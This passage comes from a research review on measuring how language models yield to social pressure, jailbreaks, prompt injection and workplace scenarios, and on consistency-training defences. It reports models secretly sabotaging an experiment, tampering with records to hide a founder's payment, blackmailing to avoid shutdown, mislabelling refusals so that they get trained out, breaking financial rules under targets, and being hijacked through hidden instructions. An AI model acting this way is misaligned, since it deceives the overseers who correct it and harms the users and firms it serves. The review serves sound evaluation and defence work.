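| Bonás and colleagues | A superior wants the task done urgently | Harmful actions rose from 12.3% to 14.8% |
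| Xiao and colleagues | A senior doctor disputes the diagnosis | GPT-4o lost 96.2% of its correct diagnoses |
| *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* | A senior figure asserts the wrong verdict | Models changed between 0% and 99.4% of correct verdicts |

The studies also differ in their tasks, models and number of turns, so the wording doesn't explain all the disagreement, but averaging their results into a general statement about authority would be meaningless. The label can still be informative within a single study. In the test by Xiao and colleagues, GPT-4o lost only 16.2% of its correct diagnoses when the user repeatedly expressed plain doubt. Among the safety reviewers, Qwen2.5 7B changed nearly all its correct verdicts, while Mistral 7B and OLMo-2 7B changed none.

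Much of what looks like "peer pressure" may likewise be a response to seeing an answer in the text rather than deference to a group. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) separated the number of times a wrong answer appears from the number of people who give it. One repeated wrong answer swayed the model 91.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for one named speaker.

Basta and colleagues partly addressed this problem by using the same sentence each time to reject the model's answer and ask for another, and changing only the cue, such as a claim of expertise. They also had people rate how strong each statement was. Testers can then compare a strong appeal to authority with an equally strong appeal to consensus. Okamoto and colleagues used separate conditions for an approval that an employee attributes to a manager and one that the employee grants as head of department. A broader label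 would combine these two messages.

### The case that the type of pressure doesn't matter

*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concluded that models weak to one form of pressure are generally weak to all. In the study, 19 models each played an emergency doctor. Over ten exchanges, a simulated patient pressed for something that clinical guidelines advise against: opioids for back pain, antibiotics for viral sinusitis, or a CT scan for a migraine-type headache. The patient used one of five tactics: fear, other people's experiences, persistent challenges, cited studies, or a confident assumption that the treatment was already settled. Each combination of model, request and tactic ran five times, for 1,425 conversations in total.

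The five tactics had success rates between 35.1% and 39.3%, and none of the ten pairwise differences was significant. Across all tactics, success rates against individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. In a regression that allowed for repeated conversations with the same model, no tactic significantly changed the odds of success, while differences between models accounted for about 64% of the remaining variation. Under every tactic, the CT scan was the easiest to obtain and opioids were the hardest. The scoring seems sound, because two physicians who reviewed 95 conversations agreed almost perfectly with the automated judges on whether the doctor had given in.

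The conclusion has to be right for six of these models, because none of them can have a rate for any one tactic that is far from its average. Mistral Medium 3.1 gave in every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 mini never did, and three others each gave in once in 75 conversations, 15 per tactic.

Across the other 13 models, the tactics had equal average success rates, but they may not have worked equally well on each model. If fear succeeds 60% of the time on one model and cited studies 12%, and the rates are reversed on another model, both tactics average 36%. The regression tested only whether a tactic was stronger or weaker across the models. It couldn't detect such a pattern because it had no term for the combination of model and tactic.

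The study could also have missed moderate differences in average strength between the tactics. Peng and colleagues calculate that it had an 80% chance of detecting a gap between two tactics only if the gap was at least 15 points. They therefore caution that the result doesn't prove the tactics are equally effective.

The paper breaks each model's results down by request, but not by tactic. GPT-5 gave in 13 times, always to a request for a CT scan. It faced each of the five tactics five times in that scenario. The published figures would be the same whether it gave in two or three times to each tactic, or every time to two tactics, three times to another and never to the remaining two.

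A table of rates by model and tactic would help, but its individual cells would be unreliable. If a model's true rate were 40% under every tactic, and each tactic were tested in 15 conversations, its highest measured rate would average about 55% and its lowest about 25%. Testing for an interaction between model and tactic across all 13 models would make better use of the data. Peng and colleagues have released their data, so anyone can run this test.

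Other studies have found that a model weak to one type of pressure is not necessarily weak to all. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 as tutors under three types of pressure. Appeals to authority worked about equally well on both, succeeding 16.8% of the time against GPT-5.2 and 15.3% against Claude. Social and emotional pressure succeeded more often against GPT-5.2 (18.1%) than Claude (8.9%), while attempts to switch the context succeeded more often against Claude (17.9%) than GPT-5.2 (7.7%). The unweighted averages across the three types are almost identical, at 14.2% for GPT-5.2 and 14.0% for Claude.

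*Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) checked the claim more directly by correlating models' failure rates under different pressures. Models that yielded to an expert's correction also tended to yield to emotional appeals (a correlation of 0.74), but models that yielded to authority tended to resist mimicry (−0.51). Correlations across a limited number of models are imprecise, so the negative figure needs confirmation.

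Huang and Zhang's results suggest a way to reconcile these findings. A model that yields to one stated opinion will probably yield to another, whatever the opinion's tone, but we can infer little from this about how the model responds to a bare dispute. The five tactics in *SycoEval-EM* all pressed for a named treatment and ran for ten exchanges, so they may resemble one another more than their names suggest.

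### Do profiles last?

A profile can be statistically reliable and still apply only to certain questions or one version of a model. Qwen's weakest point, for example, changed between Pokharel and Agrawal's two sets of questions. Its overall flip rate also varied with the language, but this doesn't show whether the ranking of the pressures changes too.

The evidence on model versions is better. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) audited eight Gemini models from three generations with 350 prompts in seven categories, such as requests for praise, false claims backed by supposed expertise, and unethical proposals. A judge scored 8,830 responses for sycophancy from 1 to 5 and recorded whether the model had challenged the user.

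The most prominent weak spot persisted across model generations. Without added safety instructions, requests for praise drew the most sycophantic answers from all eight models. The size of the weakness changed considerably, with Gemini 2.0 models challenging these requests 72% of the time, Gemini 2.5 models 43% and Gemini 3.0 models 63%. The mix of models doesn't explain this, because the average sycophancy score for these requests also changed within the Flash line, rising from 2.77 to 3.66 and then falling to 2.64.

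Keough found that the change between generations differed significantly by category. The test treats the responses as independent although they reuse the same prompts, so it overstates the certainty. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, one of the models under test, also served as the judge. DeepSeek V3 agreed with 93% of its verdicts in a sample of 582 responses, but its severity scores correlated only weakly with those of a human panel (0.23). The panel was weak evidence too, since it consisted of Keough and four people he knew, three of them relatives.

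The order of the lesser weak spots may also have changed. With all instruction conditions combined, Gemini 2.0 challenged false claims of expertise more often than unethical proposals (97.6% against 95.7%), while Gemini 3.0 challenged them less often (92.7% against 95.8%). These gaps are small, but they suggest that resistance to claimed expertise declined while resistance to flattery was recovering from its low point in Gemini 2.5. Retesting only the known weakness would have missed this decline.

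## What can a test with one scenario show, and how should several be combined?

Failure in one scenario proves that a model can fail there, but a pass shows little about how it handles other tasks or pressures. The choice of test can therefore strongly affect whether a model is judged safe. In each of three studies from 2026, some models looked safe on one test and failed another badly. A tester who runs many scenarios must still choose how to combine the results. The average, the worst case and the chance that at least one attack succeeds measure different things and can rank models differently.

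### Failures prove more than passes

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put recent models in fictional workplaces and ran each scenario 20 times per model. In one scenario, the model is a research agent at an AI company and objects to an experiment that the team decides to run anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, which refutes any claim that it would never do so. Its sabotage rate is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 34% to 74%.

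Grok 4.3 never sabotaged the experiment in secret and interfered openly in only 3 runs. In another scenario, a startup founder asks the agent to tidy up company files in a way that hides a payment to himself. There, Grok 4.3 tampered with the records in 19 of 20 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 6. A tester who ran only the sabotage scenario would have judged Grok safer than Gemini, and running only the fraud scenario would have reversed that ranking.

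Chance can't plausibly explain either difference, but Lynch and colleagues still warn against ranking models by these rates. They developed the scenarios by searching for failures in a few models, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody found a version that would make it fail. Gemini's failures also may not predict how it would behave in a real company, because it remarked in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs that the situation might be a test.

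Passing a well-known scenario is weaker evidence still, because developers can work on that scenario directly. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on a 2025 test in which models blackmailed a user to avoid shutdown, yet Lynch and colleagues found new failures in its models. Claude Opus 4.8 tampered with the founder's records in only 1 of 20 runs, but it was unreliable when judging transcripts in which another model had refused an order on ethical grounds. It labelled 74% of these refusals as compliance when told that the correct label would help train such refusals out of future models, and 3% when the stated consequence was reversed.

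### When nobody asks the agent to break the rule

In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) tested eight models as agents in simulated businesses and markets. For each decision, the pressure to break a rule came from a performance target alone, a user who asked for the violation, or a third party such as a manager or client.

The table shows two of their tasks. In one, the agent manages a fund and must not put more than a set share of it into a single high-risk asset. In the other, it sets wages and must not go below the legal minimum. Each entry is the percentage of the agent's actions that broke the rule.

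| Model | Fund limit: target only | Fund limit: user asks | Fund limit: third party | Minimum wage: target only | Minimum wage: user asks | Minimum wage: third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 55 | 0 | 38 | 3 | 100 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31 | 0 | 12 | 7 | 82 | 25 |
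| Qwen3-Max | 19 | 0 | 17 | 2 | 98 | 25 |
| GLM-5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 57 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94 | 0 | 81 | 25 | 100 | 77 |

All eight models would have received a perfect score if the only test had been a user asking the agents to exceed the fund limit. But when given only a target to meet, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen2.5 7B exceeded the same limit in more than nine out of ten actions. A request to exceed the limit may draw attention to it in a way that a target doesn't, but this can't fully explain the difference, because in the minimum wage task the agents committed far more violations when a user asked for them than when they had only a target.

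The source of the pressure also changed which model looked safer. With only a target, GPT-5.4 mini broke the fund limit 92% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 6%. Under pressure from a third party, GPT-5.4 mini never broke it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 42% of the time. Each percentage comes from only about 16 cases, each run three times, but the differences are too large for sampling error to explain easily.

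How refusals are counted can also change the result. Ling and colleagues left out cases in which the agent took no action, so that a model couldn't earn a good score by doing nothing. When users asked GLM-5 to pay less than the minimum wage, it took no action in 71% of cases. It broke the law in 57% of the cases in which it acted, or 17% of all cases. The 57% figure is fairer if the job has to get done, but the 17% figure better reflects how much harm the agent would do.

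All these results come from single decisions. Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 periods, with memory of earlier periods, and raised the performance target every ten periods. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, which had each broken the fund limit in 2% of single decisions, obeyed it throughout the first ten periods. Once the target was higher than any permitted trade could reach, they broke the limit in 90% to 100% of their actions. No model broke it in control runs where the target stayed the same. In the minimum wage task, the same two models obeyed the law for all 30 periods, even as the target rose.

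### Scenarios that rarely produce a failure

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent's software drops a rule partway through a long job. An agent can take in only a limited amount of text, so the software may replace the agent's history with a summary that keeps the goal but leaves out what the agent must not do. The researchers varied whether the summary omitted the rules, whether the task was urgent, and whether the forbidden action was technically possible. They ran each of the eight resulting conditions five times for every combination of five models and six scenarios.

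The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent took a forbidden action. Each model's figure covers 40 runs. For each scenario, the last column covers only the 50 runs in which the summary omitted the rules and the forbidden action was possible. The figures in that column are derived from the published totals.

| Scenario | All runs (95% interval) | Hy4 | GLM-5.3 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax M2.7 | Rules omitted, action possible |
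|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering a missing file | 39.0 (32.5–45.9) | 25.0 | 25.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100 |
| Preparing a software release | 22.5 (17.3–28.8) | 12.5 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 90 |
| Sorting a mailbox | 15.5 (11.1–21.2) | 17.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 62 |
| Coordinating a calendar | 11.5 (7.8–16.7) | 12.5 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 25.0 | 46 |
| Migrating a dataset | 6.0 (3.5–10.2) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 24 |
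| Improving an evaluation result | 2.0 (0.8–5.0) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 8 |

The overall rates understate the danger because the forbidden action was impossible in half the runs, which capped every rate at 50%. But the choice of scenario matters just as much in the last column, where rates range from 8% to 100%. A tester who used only the evaluation task would have recorded no failures for GPT-5.6 Luna, which failed in 45% of all runs when it had to recover a missing file.

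The file-recovery task alone would have misled a tester in a different way, by making agents seem more likely to break visible rules than they generally were. Across all six scenarios, agents took a forbidden action in 28 of the 300 runs where one was possible and the rules were still visible. The published counts imply that all 28 came from file recovery, where three of the models broke a visible rule in almost every such run.

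Ying and colleagues then tried ten more scenarios with an urgent task and a forbidden action available. Agents failed in 62% of runs when the summary omitted the rules and in none of 250 runs when the rules stayed visible. The researchers' conclusion that restoring the rules eliminates the failures holds for these ten scenarios, but not for the file-recovery task in their first experiment.

Averages over several scenarios ranked the models more consistently than single scenarios did. DeepSeek and MiniMax had the highest average failure rates in both the original six scenarios and the ten new ones, and Hy4 and GLM had the lowest. Yet in the calendar task, DeepSeek had the lowest failure rate of the five models. This variation is a good reason not to rank models on a single task.

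### One message or a whole conversation

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single-message attacks with attacks that continue over several turns. They tested 15 closed models, with 2,006 single messages for each model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all of them. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable. The table shows attack success rates in per cent for seven of the models.

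| Model | Single message | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1 | 7.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2 | 88.3 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6 | 28.9 |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the twelfth-lowest attack success rate for single messages but the lowest for multi-turn attacks. A buyer who looked only at single-message results would have rejected the model that best resisted multi-turn attacks. Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning were nearly tied on single messages, yet their multi-turn rates differed by 80 percentage points.

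The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a longer conversation, though. An attacker who can continue after a refusal can also do everything a one-message attacker can, so the chance of eventually getting the same request through shouldn't fall. The lower multi-turn rates for the Nova models suggest that the two tests used different requests or counted attempts differently. Multi-turn conversations contained nearly five attacks each on average, and each attack counted separately. Chouldechova and colleagues would object that the two rates estimate different things. The change in ranking still matters to anyone choosing between the two tests.

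Conley and Chang also divide the multi-turn attacks into five strategies, such as role-play and gradual escalation. For each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 points apart. They take this as a sign that an aggregate hides important differences between strategies. But the gap in overall multi-turn rates was already 80 points, so a general difference in vulnerability could explain most of these gaps.

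Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and instructions that companies often add to their products. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang says such guardrails reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

### Choosing a summary figure

The invented models A and B from the beginning both have an average failure rate of 10% if each attack type counts equally. A failed in 2% of trials under insistence, 4% under authority, 30% under consensus and 4% under emotion. B's rates, in the same order, were 12%, 18%, 4% and 6%.

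Suppose a company expects 70% of the pressure on its model to come from claims of consensus and 10% from each of the other types. The weighted averages are then

A: 0.7 × 30 + 0.1 × (2 + 4 + 4) = 22%

B: 0.7 × 4 + 0.1 × (12 + 18 + 6) = 6.4%

B is the better choice for this company. If the other three types remain equally common, B has the lower average when consensus makes up more than a quarter of the attempts, and A does when it makes up less.

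A weighted average suits ordinary users, whose behaviour doesn't depend on the model's weak spots. An attacker who knows the weak spots will use the most effective attack type every time. The worst-case rate is the model's failure rate under that type:

worst case(*m*) = the largest of *r*(*m*, *a*₁), …, *r*(*m*, *a*ₖ)

This gives 30% for A and 18% for B. The gap between the average and the worst case can be much wider in real models. In the grid of 30 attacks described earlier, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 9.1%, with a worst case of 82%.

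A persistent attacker can try all four types on the same item. The any-attack rate is the share of items on which at least one type succeeds, and the table of failure rates gives only a range for it. Suppose the testers tried every attack type on the same 100 items. Consensus succeeded against A on 30 of them, and the other types had 10 successes in total. A's any-attack rate is 30% if those 10 were all on items where consensus also succeeded, and 40% if no two types succeeded on the same item. By the same reasoning, B's rate is between 18% and 40%.

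If the attacks succeeded independently of one another, the any-attack rate would be

1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)(1 − *r*₃)(1 − *r*₄)

or 36.8% for A and 34.9% for B. But attacks often succeed on the same items, because some requests are easier to get through than others, so testers need to count the items directly.

A test of repeated attempts shows how far this kind of calculation can go wrong. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The testers hid malicious instructions in data that an agent would read. Over five malicious tasks, the agent followed them 57% of the time on average. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed. The actual average success rate after 25 attempts was 80%.

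These figures answer different questions about the same two models:

| Question | Figure | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the model fail if all attack types are equally common? | Plain average | 10% | 10% |
| How often does it fail if 70% of attempts claim consensus? | Weighted average | 22% | 6.4% |
| How often does an attacker succeed who uses the best attack type once per item? | Worst-case rate | 30% | 18% |
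| On how many items does at least one of the four attack types succeed? | Any-attack rate | 30–40% | 18–40% |

None of them accounts for how much harm a failure does. The five tasks in CAISI's test ranged from sending an untrusted recipient a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. CAISI argues that data theft deserves attention even though it succeeded less often, because the consequences would be much worse. Testers can allow for this by multiplying each failure rate by an estimate of the harm, but they should also report the rates separately, since people will disagree about the estimates.

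### What testers should report

Readers can choose the figure they need only if testers publish the full table of failure rates, with the number of trials and a confidence interval for each cell. In the example of A and B, with 100 trials per cell, the interval is 22% to 40% for A's worst-case rate and 12% to 27% for B's, so B's advantage is less certain than it looks from the two percentages alone. Testers should also remeasure the worst case on new items. Refusals and other cases where an agent does nothing need their own column, as the results for GLM-5 show.

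Testers who report an average should also report its weights and the reason for them. Defining the expected attacker before the test, as Chouldechova and colleagues do in their framework, would require testers to justify their weights. If nobody knows the likely mix of attacks, testers can report the average under several plausible mixes and say whether the ranking of the models changes.

Reports of the worst-case and any-attack rates should list the attack types and the number of attempts allowed for each. Adding an attack type can raise these two rates but never lower them, so a model tested against 30 types will tend to look worse than one tested against four.

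Conley and Chang propose that developers publish success rates by strategy with every new model. They also want a release held for review if the success rate of any of the most effective attack methods or content types rises by more than 3 percentage points. Publishing the rates would make profiles much easier to compare. The 3-point threshold is too strict for small samples, because it comes from the uncertainty over all 2,006 messages per model. If an attack method has only 100 prompts and succeeds a quarter of the time, the 95% interval is about 8.5 points either way, so many releases would trigger a review by chance.

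Finally, testers should hold some attack types back from developers. A developer who knows every attack in a test can train the model against those attacks, and a good score is then weak evidence that the model resists unfamiliar ones. In CAISI's test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far more vulnerable to new attacks than to existing ones. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Specialists then developed new attacks on one random part of the tasks and tried them on the rest, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time.

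Keeping attacks secret makes it harder for outsiders to check the results. Testers can reduce this problem by publishing the number and category of the hidden attacks immediately, and the attacks themselves once new ones have replaced them. Public competitions are another source of unfamiliar attacks. CAISI helped analyse a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models.

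### The cost of many scenarios

Testing several attack types in many scenarios quickly becomes expensive. Four attack types in 20 scenarios, with ten runs of each combination, require 800 runs per model. Ling and colleagues needed almost 2,500 runs per model for their 828 cases. They also had to create the cases. One language model wrote drafts, another criticised them, and the researchers reviewed them.

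With a fixed number of runs, it is usually better to add scenarios than to repeat the same one. Suppose a tester runs *S* scenarios *n* times each to estimate the average failure rate over all the scenarios that matter. The standard error of the estimate is

√[*V*ₛ/*S* + *V*ᵣ/(*S* × *n*)]

where *V*ₛ is the variance of the true failure rates between scenarios and *V*ᵣ is the variance between runs of the same scenario. Repeating a scenario reduces only the second term.

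In Ying and colleagues' ten further scenarios, the failure rate with omitted rules ranged from 20% to 100%. Allowing for sampling error, the true rates had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. If a tester spent 250 runs on one such scenario, the standard error of the estimated average failure rate across scenarios would be about 25 points. Splitting the same runs equally would reduce it to about 8 points with ten scenarios and about 4 points with 50. These figures assume that the scenarios are a fair sample of the situations the tester cares about, which is rarely true when researchers chose them because they produced failures.

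Testers can save money by running many scenarios a few times each, then running new versions of the ones with the most failures. This can miss rare failures, so testers should run scenarios where a failure would be very serious more times from the start, even if the first few runs show no failures.

A single scenario is enough for some purposes. One confirmed failure refutes a claim that a model never breaks a certain rule, as Gemini's sabotage did in 11 runs. A developer who has tried to fix a known fault can rerun the scenario that revealed it to check whether the fix works there. A company that will use an agent for one narrow job may need to test it only in that job, under the different pressures that could arise.

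One scenario can also show what causes a failure, if the tester changes only one thing. Ying and colleagues tested agents on a task where they had to prepare a change to a live computer system and then wait for approval. All 25 runs ended in an unauthorised change when the researchers' summary omitted the rules, and none of 25 did when it kept them. This is strong evidence that the missing rules caused the failures in that task, but the file-recovery results show that the same may not be true of every task.

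## Does a defence against one kind of social pressure protect against others?

Some defences against one kind of social pressure also protect against others, but few experiments have tested this directly. Training a model to ignore a user's suggested answer works well on new questions with the same kind of suggestion. Training one model against jailbreaks more than halved its sycophancy, but training it to stay calm under repeated rejection made it much easier to jailbreak. An instruction to reason before answering protected at least two small models against several kinds of social pressure at once.

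Transfer is the effect that a defence against one attack type has on robustness to another. Transfer is negative if the defence makes the model less robust to the other type.

### How consistency training works

Most of the evidence comes from consistency training, in which a model learns to respond to a prompt with added pressure as it does to the same prompt without the pressure. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of this method on Google's Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

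Both versions start from pairs of prompts. For sycophancy, the clean prompt is a multiple-choice question, and the pressured prompt adds a remark that the user prefers a wrong option. For jailbreaks, the clean prompt is a plain harmful request, and the pressured prompt disguises that request.

The output-level version is called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). The model first responds to the clean prompt, and the developer stores the response. Training then makes that response more likely when the model sees the pressured prompt:

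loss = −log *p*(stored response | pressured prompt)

Suppose the model answers "A" to the clean question, but gives "A" a probability of only 0.3 once the user says they prefer B. The loss is then about 1.2. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1.

The activation-level version, activation consistency training (ACT), leaves the response aside and works on the model's internal state while it reads the prompt:

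loss = average of ‖*h*(pressured prompt) − *h*₀(clean prompt)‖²

Here *h* stands for the activations of the model being trained and *h*₀ for those of the original model. The average covers every layer, but only the text that both prompts share at the end, because training on all the text was unstable.

An experiment without any training suggested that this could work. Irpan and colleagues ran a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on the pressured prompt but replaced its activations with those from the clean prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Replacing the activations in a single layer raised the rate to only 65%.

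Neither version needs an answer key, because the model supplies its own targets. But if the model responds badly to the clean prompt, the training only teaches it to give the same bad response under pressure. Irpan and colleagues therefore built their jailbreak training data from requests that the model refused when they were stated plainly but answered when they were disguised.

### How new was the pressure in each test?

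A model that resists pressure on new questions may have learned only to ignore the kind of remark it saw in training. A test of whether the defence transfers to other kinds of pressure has to use a kind that was absent from training.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced the output-level method in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They measured nine forms of biased reasoning, trained a model against one of them, and found less bias in the other eight as well. However, not all of these biases involve social pressure. One is a tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the list. The study also dates from early 2024, so it is better evidence that transfer is possible than that it happens in current models.

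Irpan and colleagues tested for sycophancy with the same kind of pressure they used in training, where users stated a preference for a wrong answer. The test questions came from different sets than the training questions. Both versions of the method reduced sycophancy about equally well. The results show that the training carries over to new questions, but not whether it would help against claims of consensus or emotional appeals.

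Their jailbreak test mixed methods that the model had seen in training with others that it had not. On one set of harmful requests, BCT reduced the attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. With so few successes left, BCT must have stopped most of the unfamiliar attacks too, unless they made up only a tiny part of the test. Averaged over two sets of requests for each measure, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time after BCT and 38.1% after ACT, but the BCT model answered fewer of the harmless requests that looked harmful (75.5%, compared with 88.3% for the ACT model).

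Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed the source of the training responses. Instead of learning from stored responses, the model in training responds to the pressured prompt itself. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the clean prompt, then scores that response:

loss = log *p*(response | pressured prompt) − log *p*₀(response | clean prompt)

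The loss is high when pressure has made a response much more likely than it would otherwise be. The model generates new responses at every step, so it learns from its current mistakes.

Han and colleagues also used the same kind of sycophantic pressure in training and testing. They trained on 14,222 pairs of prompts and tested on 6,000 more with the same format but different questions. Averaged over three models, the share of answers that matched the user's wrong suggestion fell from 15.4% to 8.1% after their training and to 11.2% after BCT.

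In both papers, the users in the sycophancy tests suggested only wrong answers. A model that ignored every suggestion, including correct ones, would therefore do well. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might have learned to ignore too much. Counting how often a trained model accepts a correct suggestion would show whether this had happened.

Han and colleagues first tested the defences on new jailbreak requests that used a familiar type of disguise. BCT and the on-policy method both reduced the attack success rate from 32–38% to 4% or less on each of three models. The researchers then trained a separate language model to attack each defended model, so that the attacks could change in ways the training data had not covered. This attacker succeeded about 97% of the time against the undefended models, but almost never against those trained with the on-policy method.

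The paper gives conflicting figures for how well BCT resisted the same attacker. Its results section reports an average attack success rate of 5%, its abstract implies 13%, and its introduction gives 87%. The 5% figure agrees with the results for individual models, which were about 12%, 4% and close to zero. If 5% is right, the on-policy method's average advantage was only a few percentage points.

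The two methods may differ more in their side effects. After BCT against jailbreaks, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored in single digits on all three tests of general ability, while training with the on-policy version preserved much more of its ability. BCT also made this model refuse many more harmless requests.

### Training against one threat and testing on others

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B against one threat each and tested every copy on four: sycophancy, jailbreaks, frustration and prefill attacks. Frustration here means the distressed-sounding replies that Gemma models tend to give when a user keeps rejecting their answers. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's response so that the model seems to have agreed already.

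Lower figures are better in every column.

| Training | Sycophancy ratio | Jailbreak success | Frustration score | Prefill effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Against sycophancy (MLPCT) | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Against jailbreaks (BCT) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Against frustration (BCT) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The sycophancy ratio is how far a user's wrong suggestion shifts the model's answers after training, divided by how far it shifted them before. A ratio of 0.42 means the shift shrank by 58%. The frustration score is a judge's rating from 0 to 10, averaged over a conversation about maths puzzles. The prefill effect is how much more often the model complies with harmful requests when the attacker writes the start of the model's response. MLPCT is an activation-level method like ACT, but it compares activations inside each layer's MLP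 components.

The clearest positive transfer is from jailbreaks to sycophancy. Training against jailbreaks reduced the sycophancy ratio from 1.00 to 0.42, although the training data contained no sycophancy prompts. BCT alone can't explain the drop, because the frustration copy also used BCT and its sycophancy ratio barely changed.

The clearest negative transfer is from frustration to jailbreaks. Training against frustration reduced the frustration score from 4.50 to 0.54 but raised the jailbreak success rate from 0.49 to 0.87, which a developer who tested only for frustration would have missed.

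Gautam and colleagues argue that a defence transfers when both threats call for the same correction and backfires when they call for opposite ones. Under both sycophantic pressure and jailbreaks, the model should give its normal response despite a confident but misleading context. Frustration training teaches the model to stay calm and keep helping, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

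This explanation is plausible, but one result in the table doesn't fit it. Training against jailbreaks reduced the frustration score from 4.50 to 0.81, a larger proportional improvement than it made to sycophancy. If refusing and continuing to help were opposite corrections, this training should have made frustration worse. Perhaps the copy trained against jailbreaks gave plainer replies, which the judge rated as calm. The researchers came up with their explanation after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new pairs of threats.

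The other apparent case of negative transfer, from sycophancy to frustration, may be due more to the training method than to the threat. Training against sycophancy raised the frustration score from 4.50 to 5.91, but the copy trained this way was the only one trained with MLPCT. When Gautam and colleagues used MLPCT, ACT and a related method against frustration, all three made the model more frustrated. Both copies in the table trained with BCT became less frustrated. Training another copy against sycophancy with BCT would show whether the threat made any difference.

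Training against jailbreaks did not reduce their success rate in this table, which went from 0.49 to 0.51, so it is hard to argue that the model learned to refuse more reliably and that this also protected it from sycophancy. Irpan and colleagues, by contrast, found that BCT significantly reduced jailbreaks on every model they tested, including Gemma 3 27B. The two studies used different training data and fine-tuning set-ups, so the failure may be specific to this experiment.

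All three copies seem to resist prefill attacks better than the original, but the measure could be misleading. It subtracts the compliance rate without the prefill from the rate with it. If training makes a model comply with more harmful requests in general, the difference can shrink without the model becoming safer. This could well have happened to the frustration copy, which was also far easier to jailbreak.

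The table covers a single model and gives no confidence intervals, so it can't show how large or how common these effects are. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge the first limitation and note that results on jailbreak transfer varied between models.

Protection transferred much more completely within a single attack type. In a separate experiment, Gautam and colleagues gave a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model harmless biographical facts about a historical or fictional figure. With 32 facts, the untrained model adopted the identity of a harmful figure 93% of the time. BCT on facts about Hitler alone reduced this to 0%, and did the same for 43 figures absent from training. Training on Gandhi worked equally well, so the model seems to have learned to ignore such facts in general. ACT transferred less reliably. After ACT on facts about Hitler, the model no longer adopted Saddam Hussein's identity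 but still adopted Attila's.

Even a defence against one kind of sycophancy may not fully transfer to other kinds. In trial runs on the smaller Gemma 3 4B, another activation-level method removed at least 95% of the effect of a suggested wrong answer, except in runs that mixed in general training data. In the runs where it did so, the model still gave sycophantic responses 71% to 80% of the time on a separate benchmark from Anthropic. Gautam and colleagues report that none of the consistency methods they tried worked on this benchmark.

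Consistency training can also make sycophancy worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) found that methods that reliably reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) consistently increased sycophancy. To explore why, they compared how an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model labelled the same prompts, and found about ten times as much disagreement on the reward hacking prompts as on the sycophancy prompts. They take this as evidence that the models are already consistently sycophantic, so selecting for consistency strengthens the sycophancy. They recommend safety tests after any consistency training.

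Pairing each pressured prompt with a clean one avoids part of this problem, because the clean prompt contains no user opinion to agree with. The method still requires a good response to the clean prompt.

### From one social pressure to another

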